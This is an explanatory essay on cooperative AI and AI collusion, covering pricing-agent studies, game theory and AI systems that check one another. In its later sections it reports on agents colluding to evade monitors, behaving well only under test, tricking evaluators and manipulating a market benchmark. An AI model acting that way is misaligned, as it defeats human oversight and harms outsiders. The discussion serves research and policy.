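# Promoting AI Cooperation While Warning Against AI Collusion: How Researchers Put Both Messages to Governments

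## What cooperation and collusion mean when AI systems interact

Cooperative AI is a research field that studies how artificial intelligence can help agents, human or artificial, reach jointly better outcomes. Researchers in the field also warn about AI collusion, which is cooperation between AI systems that is unwanted, usually because it harms outsiders or breaks a rule. They raise both subjects with governments. They are mainly concerned with AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and especially with agents that work for different owners and encounter each other.

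Suppose two companies draw water from the same river, and each has an AI agent in charge of its pumps. We can borrow the rules from a simulation in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a study of coordination among agents built on language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). A pool holds 100 units. In each round, every agent chooses how much to take, and whatever remains then doubles, up to the limit of 100. The game runs for 12 rounds unless the pool falls below 5 units and collapses. If each of our two agents takes 50 in the first round, each company has 50 units and the river is dry. If they settle on 25 each, as everyone would hope, the remaining 50 units grow back to 100 every round, and each company has 300 units after 12 rounds.

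The same two companies might also compete in a market through agents that set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two language-model agents in a simulated market settled on prices about 22% above the competitive benchmark, which is the price at which neither seller could gain by changing its own price in a single round. The researchers had made these agents "patient" by giving later profits a high weight, and the agents stressed avoiding price wars in their written reasons for their prices. Impatient agents priced competitively. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) also obtained above-competitive prices, again from agents that nobody had told to collude.

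From the agents' side the two cases are hard to tell apart. Each agent passes up a quick gain, a bigger draw of water or a rival's customers, and this pays only as long as the other agent does the same. Both pairs cooperate, in the plain sense that they act together in a way that benefits those taking part. The difference lies with the outsiders, the people, firms or AI systems that the arrangement affects but that have no part in it. A town downstream gains from the water deal, while customers pay for the price deal. (Definitions of collusion differ, and some also require secrecy.)

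### Mixed motives and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, classifies interactions by how far the parties' interests agree. *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds cooperative AI research, describes three classes. In a fully cooperative setting, what is good for one agent is equally good for all, while in a fully competitive one, what is good for one is always bad for the others. Everything in between is a mixed-motive setting, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. Examples include families, workplaces and people who fish from the same lake.

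The textbook model of a mixed-motive setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues' *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out the field's agenda. The first number in each cell is company A's payoff and the second is company B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
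|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A defects** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Either way, A gets half a point more by defecting. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0, when each would have gotten 1 if both had cooperated.

The table roughly fits both opening cases. A company on the river cooperates by drawing 25 units and defects by taking more, while a seller in the market cooperates by keeping the price up and defects by undercutting. But the table doesn't show how outsiders fare. The town downstream does best in the top left cell, where both companies cooperate. Customers in the market would much prefer the bottom right, where both sellers defect and prices are low, and one could say that competition law exists to keep sellers in this Prisoner's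 Dilemma.

The one-shot game has no cooperative equilibrium, that is, no stable pair of choices in which the players cooperate. But real companies meet more than once, and Dafoe and colleagues explain that a game that repeats indefinitely does have such equilibria, because a player can answer a defection in one round by defecting in the next. Whether cooperation holds then depends on how much the players value future rounds, which fits the finding that patient pricing agents kept prices high and impatient ones did not.

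### Why aligned agents can still produce bad outcomes

Much AI safety research aims at alignment, which means getting an AI system to act on the values and preferences of its principal (the person or organisation for which it acts). The table shows why aligning every agent with its own user might not be enough for good outcomes. Even if the agents of companies A and B each act exactly on their own company's preferences, both agents defect in the one-shot game and both companies get 0, although neither agent is faulty.

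Pricing agents pose the opposite problem. Two well-aligned agents reach the result that suits their owners, and the cost falls on customers, whose preferences neither agent serves. Aligning the agents more closely with their owners does not help those customers and could make things worse.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give a more everyday example: an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Selfish diners could always have done this, but the effort of making the calls stopped most of them, and the assistant removes that effort. Hammond and colleagues also make a much stronger claim, that capable and aligned agents with arbitrarily similar objectives may still produce arbitrarily disastrous outcomes. They are claiming only that this can happen, and give no sense of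 how often it would. They also concede that aligned agents can do little to help when their principals are badly at odds, though they think pure conflict is fairly rare in practice.

Dafoe and colleagues describe alignment as a "vertical" problem between a human and the machine that serves that human, and cooperative AI as mainly about "horizontal" problems between several principals whose preferences all count. Researchers in cooperative AI take those preferences as given and study how the parties can do better together.

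In its course, the Cooperative AI Foundation raises the objection that developers could simply build agents that are friendly to everyone. It replies that developers have clear financial reasons to build agents that are strategic and hard to exploit as well as helpful. That seems right, but there is a second difficulty. Friendliness toward other agents would help in the river case but do harm in the price case, because an agent that goes easy on whoever it meets will go easy on its owner's competitors.

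### Where the field came from

Dafoe and colleagues, most of them then at the AI company DeepMind, wrote their paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in December 2020. They argued that AI research had focused too much on games with a winner and a loser. Its famous successes had come in chess, go and two-player poker, partly because such games are mathematically tractable. To check this impression, they looked at which kinds of multi-agent work different fields cite. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of those citations went to work on situations of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics. The numbers are rough because they sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", but the gap is wide. Pure conflict is also an odd thing to specialise in, because the great majority of the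 144 distinct games with two players and two options each in a standard catalogue contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives two of the three a chance to cooperate, if only against the third.

That last remark already involves collusion, and the paper explicitly names it among the possible downsides of the research, so the warning has been part of the agenda from the start. Dafoe and colleagues wanted to promote cooperative competence, the abilities that let agents cooperate: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and using institutions such as norms, contracts and courts.

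The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity with a $15 million commitment from the philanthropic funder Macroscopic Ventures, developed around this programme. Its stated aim is to support work that makes advanced AI better at cooperating, in ways that benefit everyone. Dafoe is a trustee, as are Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. The foundation mostly funds research and trains researchers. For 2024, its *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* lists £657,000 in new grants, 16 doctoral fellows chosen from 150 applications, and a contest with 197 participants.

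In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and the British research agency ARIA in a larger call for proposals, the *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*. The call covers agents that different actors deploy on shared digital infrastructure, and it mentions new opportunities for cooperation and new risks in the same sentence.

### Three ways for a group of agents to fail

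The fullest account of those risks is the February 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues. It has 44 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim, according to a note in the report. They study multi-agent risks, which arise from interactions between AI systems rather than from one system alone. They sort the failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goal.

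Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot make their actions fit together. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this by training two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 on different driving customs. One learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This is unsurprising given their opposite rules, so the result is more an illustration than a discovery. It does show that agents can each be competent under their own convention and still fail together. The model is also very old by now. The researchers expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another.

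When the goals differ, they call the failure conflict, which they define broadly as any result in a mixed-motive setting where another result would have made at least one agent better off and none worse off. Their example is GovSim, a test by Piatti and colleagues (2024) and the source of the river arithmetic above. In it, fifteen language models had to manage fishing in a lake, grazing on a common pasture, and industrial pollution. Even the most advanced models sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Typically one agent took too much, others responded by taking more, and the stock collapsed.

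Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence is mixed on whether newer ones do better. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger models survived more often in GovSim. But *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that overdraw a shared energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably bring cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

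The report uses "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, and the standard setting for it is a market. Adaptive pricing software spread through German petrol stations from 2017. Economists found that adoption raised margins over wholesale prices by 28% where two stations competed with each other and by 9% across all markets with any competition. Hammond and colleagues think these results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude. They infer this from the margins, since nobody has a record of an agreement and there may never have been one. The pricing algorithms were not AI agents in the modern sense. Algorithms have set prices for decades in air travel, hospitality and retail, according to the CMA's *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026), a post from Britain's competition regulator. Language-model agents are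 more capable and can fill the same role.

Collusion is the only one of the three problems in which cooperation between the agents causes the harm. In the driving and GovSim cases, the agents failed to cooperate, and better cooperation would have improved the outcome. At the petrol stations, the software did cooperate, and customers would have been better off if it had been worse at it. Hammond and colleagues point out that in conflict and collusion the agents' objectives are at odds with the outcome people want, so more capable agents could make the results worse.

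### One field, two requests

The Cooperative AI Foundation's February 2025 announcement, *New Report*, presented this scheme as a basis for policymakers. Its one-sentence summary defines miscoordination and conflict as failures to cooperate, and collusion as "undesirable cooperation in contexts like markets". An official who takes the list as advice has to want more cooperation between AI systems to avoid miscoordination and conflict, but less to avoid collusion.

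The Cooperative AI Foundation's fellowships and summer school also address both cooperation and collusion. The Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes one fellow who will study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, another who plans decoy agents that probe for collusion, and a third who works on building consensus. Its *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026) reports that Hammond listed detecting and preventing AI collusion among the promising research areas at the August 2026 summer school in Toronto, and that the programme also covered how to get language-model agents to cooperate in social dilemmas.

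Researchers in the same field ask governments both to support cooperation between AI systems and to guard against it, sometimes in the same document. The two requests are consistent because they concern different settings and different effects on outsiders. But both kinds are called "cooperation", so a busy reader must work out each time which one the author means.

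## Why the same abilities produce both cooperation and collusion

Dafoe and colleagues group four abilities under cooperative competence: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. All four are dual-use, meaning they serve both helpful and harmful ends. The harmful ends include collusion and coercion (using threats or force to get something from another party).

### Four abilities with two uses each

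An agent understands another in this sense when it takes adequate account of what the other will probably do, or of the beliefs and preferences behind it. A strategy that has adapted to others by trial and error also counts, even without conscious thought. A self-driving car with this ability can tell that a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone may not have seen it. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example is tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Cooperating first may bring cooperation in return, answering a defection in kind deters the next one, and resuming cooperation when the other player does lets the pair recover from a mistake. The strategy is also simple enough for the other player to work out. But a pricing agent can play tit-for-tat with a competitor's prices, and these same strengths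 then help the two sellers keep prices up. Understanding another agent also helps with coercion, because it reveals the target's weaknesses.

Communication helps agents settle on a joint plan. In the Stag Hunt game, two hunters do best if both go after a stag, but one who tries it alone does badly, so a hunter who doubts the other settles for a hare. If one of them can say "stag" and be believed, the other will go for the stag too, and the first then does best by keeping their word. Bidders who want to rig an auction have much the same problem, and talking solves it for them too. Where interests partly conflict, agents also have to learn to send messages that others accept as honest and to spot dishonest ones. Dafoe and colleagues point out that coercion benefits from these same skills, and so does fraud. Hammond and colleagues describe a trading agent, rewarded in training only for profit,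 that learned to manipulate a financial benchmark and so misled others about market conditions.

Players can solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma through binding commitments but not through talk alone, because each gains by defecting whatever the other says. Suppose company A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if company B cooperates. With the payoffs from the earlier table, B now gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it no longer gains by defecting. An everyday example is a driver who will let another car into the lane as long as it keeps moving.

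A conditional promise has the same form as a threat: if you do this, I will do that. Both depend on credibility, the other side's belief that the speaker will follow through. Hammond and colleagues therefore call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". They note that ransomware is more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Their gravest example is the Soviet system nicknamed Dead Hand, built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were out of action. It made the threat of retaliation believable by leaving little chance to override it. AI agents could bring the same problem to many smaller matters, because some commitments are credible only to the extent that humans cannot step in, which gives people a reason to hand them over to a machine.

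A reputation system in an online marketplace is a typical example of institutions, the fourth ability. It lets strangers trade because a seller with good ratings has something to lose by cheating. Reputation systems on the dark web do the same for criminals, and Dafoe and colleagues list them among the harms that better cooperation can bring.

Cooperation also often involves coercion. Legal contracts help people cooperate partly because each party agrees to accept punishment if it breaks the terms. Punishment can also help parties cooperate without a contract or court, as long as they keep dealing with each other.

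### A repeated game between two sellers

The numbers in this example are invented. Two sellers, A and B, each set a high or a low price in every round. The first number in each cell is A's profit for the round and the second is B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
| **A prices low** | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

In a single round this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both sellers price low. Now let the game go on with no known last round. We also need a discount factor, written δ, which is a number between 0 and 1 that tells us how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth now. A patient seller has a δ near 1. (We can also read δ as the chance that there will be another round at all.)

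Suppose each seller follows a simple rule: price high until somebody undercuts, and from then on price low forever. If both keep to it, each seller's profits are worth

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A seller who undercuts gets 15 once and then 6 in every later round, which is worth

15 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 6δ, or 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, and so

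δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9, or about 0.56.

The top of the fraction is what a seller gains at once by undercutting, and the bottom is the gap between the profit from undercutting and the profit under punishment. With δ = 0.5, high prices are worth 20 to each seller and undercutting is worth 21, so a seller does better by undercutting. With δ = 0.6, the amounts are 25 and 24, so keeping prices high is the better choice. The threat of punishment is believable because, once both sellers price low, a seller who went back to the high price alone would get 2 instead of 6.

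The sellers can collude without exchanging messages, as long as each sees the other's price and expects the other to react. This is called tacit collusion.

High prices can last when the condition holds, but the sellers may not reach them, since pricing low in every round is also stable, however patient they are. Dafoe and colleagues similarly argue that agents often need more understanding to move to a cooperative arrangement than to keep one going, because they have no experience of the new arrangement to rely on. The condition also fails if both sellers know which round is the last. Nobody can punish undercutting in the last round, so both undercut there. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

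*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also found the link between patience and high prices in a second language model, GPT-5-mini, but the size of the effect depended on the model. Patient pairs of GPT-5-mini agents priced 57% above the competitive benchmark, compared with 22% for the first model, and short-sighted pairs priced 29% below the benchmark.

### Adding the outsiders

So far the example has left out buyers. Suppose they lose 12 per round when both prices are high rather than low. The sellers' joint profit rises from 12 to 20, a gain of 8, so buyers and sellers together are 4 worse off.

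Two fishing firms on a lake could face exactly the same payoffs. Limiting the catch replaces pricing high, and taking as much as the boats can carry replaces pricing low. In this example, restraint also benefits outsiders by 3 per round, perhaps because villages on the far shore depend on the same fish.

| Per round, compared with no cooperation | Two sellers | Two fishing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor needed | 5/9 | 5/9 |
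| Joint gain to the two firms | +8 | +8 |
| Effect on outsiders | −12 | +3 |
| Total | −4 | +11 |

Two agents for fishing firms would go through the same calculation as two agents for sellers, make the same threat and need the same patience. That calculation doesn't include the effect on outsiders, so an inspector who had a complete record of both pairs' reasoning, with the words "price" and "fish" blacked out, could not tell which pair was colluding.

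Even the fishing case depends on whom we count. A smaller catch may raise the price of fish, just as cartels raise prices by limiting output. If shoppers lost 12 as a result, outsiders would be 9 worse off overall and the total would be −1, even though the agents would be doing the same thing as before.

A measure that weakens cooperation in one case will also weaken it in the other. Suppose a regulator could make all such agents less patient, so that δ fell from 0.6 to 0.5. The price arrangement would collapse, which would benefit buyers, but the fishing arrangement would collapse too. Likewise, a measure that strengthens cooperation in one case will strengthen it in the other. Hammond and colleagues mention that greater concern for future rewards has improved cooperation in simulated social dilemmas, and developers might well want to build this disposition into agents that share a lake,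 but it led to collusion in the pricing experiments.

### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation can also be sustained without repeated interaction. AI agents are software, so in principle one agent could read another's code before deciding how to treat it. Open-source game theory studies games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before choosing a move. The move can depend on what the program reads, which amounts to a conditional commitment and makes cooperation possible even in a single round.

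Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, apply this theory to AI systems meant to check each other. Some safety methods have one AI system monitor another, or have two debate to expose each other's errors. If each system is tempted to report the other, but both do better by their own standards when neither reports than when both do, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is then collusion, and the outsiders are the humans who rely on the check. As some evidence for this worry, the paper cites reports on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which AI agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some even ended their own runs to get information for others.

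The simplest cooperative program in this theory is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program, since CliqueBot would defect against it. But CliqueBot is fragile, because it also defects against a program that behaves identically but is written slightly differently.

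DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", avoids this. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no program can exploit it.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates. Both find a proof if the maximum length is large enough, even though the reasoning looks circular. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". If it has a short enough proof, the program will find that proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. This meets the theorem's condition, so a proof exists and both copies cooperate.

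Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments using a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. The researchers entered eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, DupocBot, and a version of tit-for-tat that simulates how its opponent would treat an unconditional cooperator and copies the result. They then simulated 1,000 populations with random starting mixtures of these programs. Programs that scored above average became more common over time.

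When the programs could read each other's code in full, all 1,000 populations ended in complete cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat program. Mutual defection was also stable in principle, but no population ended there. The result was fairly robust to changes in the set of programs. The lowest rate of full cooperation was 97.5% of populations, after the researchers added two "trolls", one of which cooperates with everyone except DupocBot.

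Real AI agents will seldom see each other's complete code. They may be able to ask another system a few questions, or they may know only which company made it. So the researchers also gave each program a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability for each. They call this partial transparency and measure it on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the list removes.

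A program with a blurred picture of its opponent needs a rule for when to risk cooperating. In the experiments, it cooperates if its picture gives a high enough probability that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it could identify it with certainty. The required probability is called the program's caution, so a program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if that probability is at least 80%. The researchers tried one kind of blur that made programs easy to confuse if they behaved alike, and another that made them easy to confuse if their code looked alike. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became possible.

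| Caution | Blur by similar behaviour | Blur by similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs needed to know more about each other to cooperate, and the change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and blur by behaviour, mutual defection was the only stable outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations defected except in three narrow ranges, where they cycled without settling and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

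Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers of safety methods should pay attention to how much AI agents can find out about each other. That advice follows from their model, but the model has only eight short programs and one game, and they say much remains to be done before the theory applies to large language models. The neat thresholds also assume an answer to an unsolved question about the length of mathematical proofs, which affects two of the pairings between programs. If the answer goes the other way, 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation when they can read everything. But for the more cautious programs, cooperation then also becomes possible at some low levels of transparency, with gaps in between, so it is only roughly true that more transparency means more cooperation.

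They also prove a limit on what transparency can do. Suppose each player could always swap its program for one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Then reading the other program reveals nothing useful, and the outcome is the same as in the ordinary game, here mutual defection. Only information tied to actual behaviour makes a difference. In practice, an agent that can tell a test from the real thing can behave well in the test and do as it likes afterwards, whether the tester is a human or another agent.

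### Transparency as a way to build trust

Hammond and colleagues hope to use the same mechanism. They regard mutual distrust as a major cause of harmful conflict, and they suggest that AI agents could overcome it in ways that people cannot. An agent could let others read its code, or let them run a copy of it beforehand to see what it would do. The researchers recommend work on making such methods practical, but concede that reading another agent's code had no practical applications when they wrote.

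Some evidence suggests that language models could take part. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers had scrambled all the names in the code. Newer models would presumably do better. The researchers then had agents using another model, Kimi K2, write programs that played against each other. After every ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told to avoid deception and exploitation, some to deceive where it helped, and some to earn as much as possible.

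The results only partly support the hope. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of the honest agents was stable, but so was a population of the deceptive ones. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximised their earnings displaced both other types. The programs relied on the opponent's code most in the first set of rounds, and afterwards responded mainly to how the opponent had played. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they drifted toward simple variants of tit-for-tat. Agents with a history together may therefore not need to read each other's code to cooperate, and hiding the code may not stop them from colluding.

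Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner nonetheless see open-source games as a promising basis for safety among AI agents, and they mention collusion only as something to study when more than two agents play. Duclaux and colleagues see danger in the same kind of game. The two groups have similar backgrounds. Kleiman-Weiner helped create GovSim, the test in which language models try not to empty a lake of fish, as did Bernhard Schölkopf and Zhijing Jin, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with Duclaux. Both groups also expect agents to cooperate more easily when they can inspect each other. They differ because Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind agents that trade or negotiate for different owners, while Duclaux and colleagues have in mind agents whose job is to report each other.

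It also matters who can see the agents' code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner count it as an advantage that regulators and security teams could inspect the programs. The 2026 results don't contradict this, because they concern what agents know about each other. But a rule requiring companies to publish their agents' code would reveal it to rival agents as well as the regulator. If companies instead showed the code to an inspector in confidence, competing pricing agents would have less information to use in colluding, but honest trading partners would not get the assurance that Hammond and colleagues want them to have.

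## Whether making AI systems better at cooperating is good on balance

If the same abilities let agents agree to share a river and to fix prices, anyone who wants to improve those abilities needs some reason to expect more agreements of the first kind than the second. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large gains in cooperative competence tend to raise welfare overall, provided that many parties share in them. They treat this as a baseline for further research and support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history. The hypothesis does not cover a gain that goes to only one company, one country or one kind of agent.

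### Testing the hypothesis

By definition, better cooperation helps those who cooperate. Any harm to outsiders is a side effect, and Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that the direct gains will often outweigh it when many parties become better at cooperating at the same time. They admit that this depends on the setting and on which abilities improve.

We can get a feel for how much it depends on the setting from the invented numbers for the two sellers and the two fishing firms. Both pairs gained 8 per round, while outsiders lost 12 from the price deal and gained 3 from the fishing deal, for totals of −4 and +11. Suppose AI agents everywhere got better at cooperating, and that a share *p* of the new deals resembled the fishing deal while the rest resembled the price deal. The average effect on everyone together would be

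11*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 4,

which is positive once *p* passes 4/15, or about 27%. Most of the new deals could be cartels and the world would still come out ahead. But the average effect on outsiders would be

3*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 12,

which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. Other numbers would move both thresholds, but the one for outsiders would always be higher, because they don't get the 8.

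Most people are outsiders to some deals and insiders to others, so a shopper who loses to a cartel may gain from another deal. It therefore matters how many people share in the gains. If AI agents work faithfully for their owners, the insiders' gains go to those owners, so who benefits depends on who has a capable agent. Hammond and colleagues worry that people with stronger agents, or more of them, could out-negotiate or exploit everyone else. They expect the problem to grow if better performance costs more per use.

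If the agents instead pursue goals that no person gave them, no human gets the 8. People are then outsiders to every deal, and only the 80% threshold is relevant to them. This possibility is no longer hypothetical. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, investigated how OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to hack Hugging Face.

The second argument is about coercion. Research on cooperation may unavoidably make agents better at threats and manipulation too, but Dafoe and colleagues expect these gains to largely cancel out when all sides improve, much as two chess players who both train end up about evenly matched. Gains in cooperative skill add up instead, and each party has a reason to help others cooperate better.

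There is some evidence for this kind of cancelling. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Wang and Wellman (2020) on spoofing, a trading trick that misleads others about the state of the market. Spoofers could adapt to better detectors, but their spoofing became less effective as they did. Still, the chess comparison assumes that both players train. If AI systems get better at persuading people and people don't get better at resisting, nothing offsets the AI systems' gains. Even when the two sides are evenly matched, they waste effort on deceiving and on detecting deception.

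Dafoe and colleagues concede that the argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth around. For destructive threats they rely on deterrence, and point out that leaders with nuclear weapons have become much more careful with each other. That is a fair reading of the record so far, but the record covers only human leaders. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which AI agents ran eight simulated nations. All five language models escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions and with peaceful options available. Those models are old and a simulation is very different from a real crisis, but I would not assume that AI systems will show the same restraint as human leaders.

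Dafoe and colleagues infer from history that large cooperative structures have tended to do better than small parasitic or warring ones, so better cooperation should favour large, inclusive groups. In biology, single cells joined into larger organisms, and some organisms into colonies. Human tribes grew into cities and then states, which now trade across the globe.

Doing better in this sense means surviving and spreading, not benefiting everyone affected. Cooperation has served humans well but was a disaster for the species they hunted to extinction. If AI systems form the next large cooperative structure, the historical pattern does not guarantee people a place in it. Dafoe and colleagues also complicate their own case by suggesting that competition between groups drove all these transitions. If so, the best way to teach agents to cooperate may be to have them compete in teams, which may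 make it hard to train cooperative skill without also training skill in coercion.

### When AI systems check one another

In some arrangements, people don't want AI systems to cooperate with each other. Supervising advanced AI may soon take more time and skill than people have, so many researchers propose giving part of the job to other AI systems. Hammond and colleagues think such schemes will be necessary if progress continues at its current rate, because safety methods have to improve about as fast as the systems they cover. But the schemes depend on the systems having different objectives, and they fail if the system doing the checking cooperates with the one being checked.

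The main objection from AI safety to making AI systems better at cooperating is that a system assigned to check another could collude with it. Spreading the ability widely does not help, because both the checker and the system under review would gain it. The harm is also hard to notice, because a check that failed through collusion looks just like one that found nothing wrong.

Eric Drexler argues that such checks can work even on very capable AI systems, because collusion depends on conditions that designers can control. He made this case in 2022, while a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and restated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. One could object that if several systems much smarter than people would all do better by cooperating, they will probably find a way to do it, perhaps one that their designers never considered.

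| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A scheme that survives some refusals | A scheme that fails if anyone refuses |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | Few and limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge of the situation |

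In Drexler's design, several AI systems compete to propose plans, and others compete to find faults in them. People use this advice to choose a plan, specialised agents carry out the steps, and separate systems monitor the work and report back to people. None of the systems has to be trustworthy, because a single critic that does its job can expose a deception. Drexler also thinks good engineering favours such designs anyway, since developers who want reliable answers have reason to use varied systems and to give each one only the information its task requires.

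The theory of repeated games supports parts of this. A system that makes only one decision cannot punish or reward another later, so it cannot make the threat that kept the two sellers' prices high. In the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that knew too little about each other mostly defected.

Copies of the same model are harder to deal with because they may be able to cooperate without exchanging messages or expecting future rounds. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that faces a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably choose whatever it chooses, so it should cooperate. Hammond and colleagues list such reasoning among the promising ways to avoid conflict between AI agents. But research that made agents better at it would help copies cooperate both when they trade with each other and when they are supposed to check each other. A cautious designer would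 therefore count any number of copies as one checker. This would make additional checkers more expensive, because training a different model costs far more than running another copy.

Opposed goals are also hard to arrange. A developer can reward a critic for each fault it finds in another system's proposal, which sets the two against each other on that task. But they might still share some other interest. That would put them in a mixed-motive setting, where both could gain from a deal, which is impossible only in pure conflict.

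Drexler was also writing mainly about systems that answer questions one at a time, without memory of earlier ones. AI agents that work in teams over many steps have to exchange messages and track what the others have done, which moves them toward the left-hand column.

Hammond and colleagues don't try to refute Drexler, but they reply that there are "very few investigations" of whether these safety schemes withstand collusion, or of how to make them more robust. Most of the remedies they found in the literature are for markets, such as making sellers choose from a coarser set of prices. The idea still lacks a proper test, although Drexler recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it around 1990. Drexler seems right that nobody has shown collusion to be inevitable, but a developer who relies on such a scheme needs evidence that it works with the systems in question, not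 just an argument that it could.

### Differential development

The field's main answer to these worries is differential development, which means advancing the abilities that favour beneficial cooperation ahead of those that favour harm. At the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminar *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* in March 2022, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare and avoid those that are "dangerously dual-use". They added that judging whether progress is differential requires a way to define and measure it, and they presented early work on both.

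Dafoe and colleagues had already suggested some candidates, including cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. An agent can ignore a cheap-talk channel if listening to it does more harm than good, so skill at using such channels should favour cooperation over coercion. This assumes the listener can tell when a channel is doing harm, which a person or a weak agent may be unable to do when facing a very persuasive agent.

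Another candidate is the multilateral commitment, such as a legal contract, which takes effect only if several parties agree to it. A threat usually does not need the victim's consent, so agents that were good at making contracts but bad at binding themselves alone could make many useful deals and few credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues raise this only as a question. They also mention tools that make honesty easier, including trusted mediators and hardware that can verify what an agent has observed.

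All these candidates protect the parties to a deal from each other, but they do much less for outsiders. Two sellers can use cheap talk to settle on a price, and a cartel agreement is a multilateral commitment to which every member consents. Verified observations would help the cartel too, because its members could check that nobody was secretly undercutting. The candidates may well separate cooperation from coercion, but separating it from collusion is a different problem, because the customers who pay the agreed price never consent to the deal.

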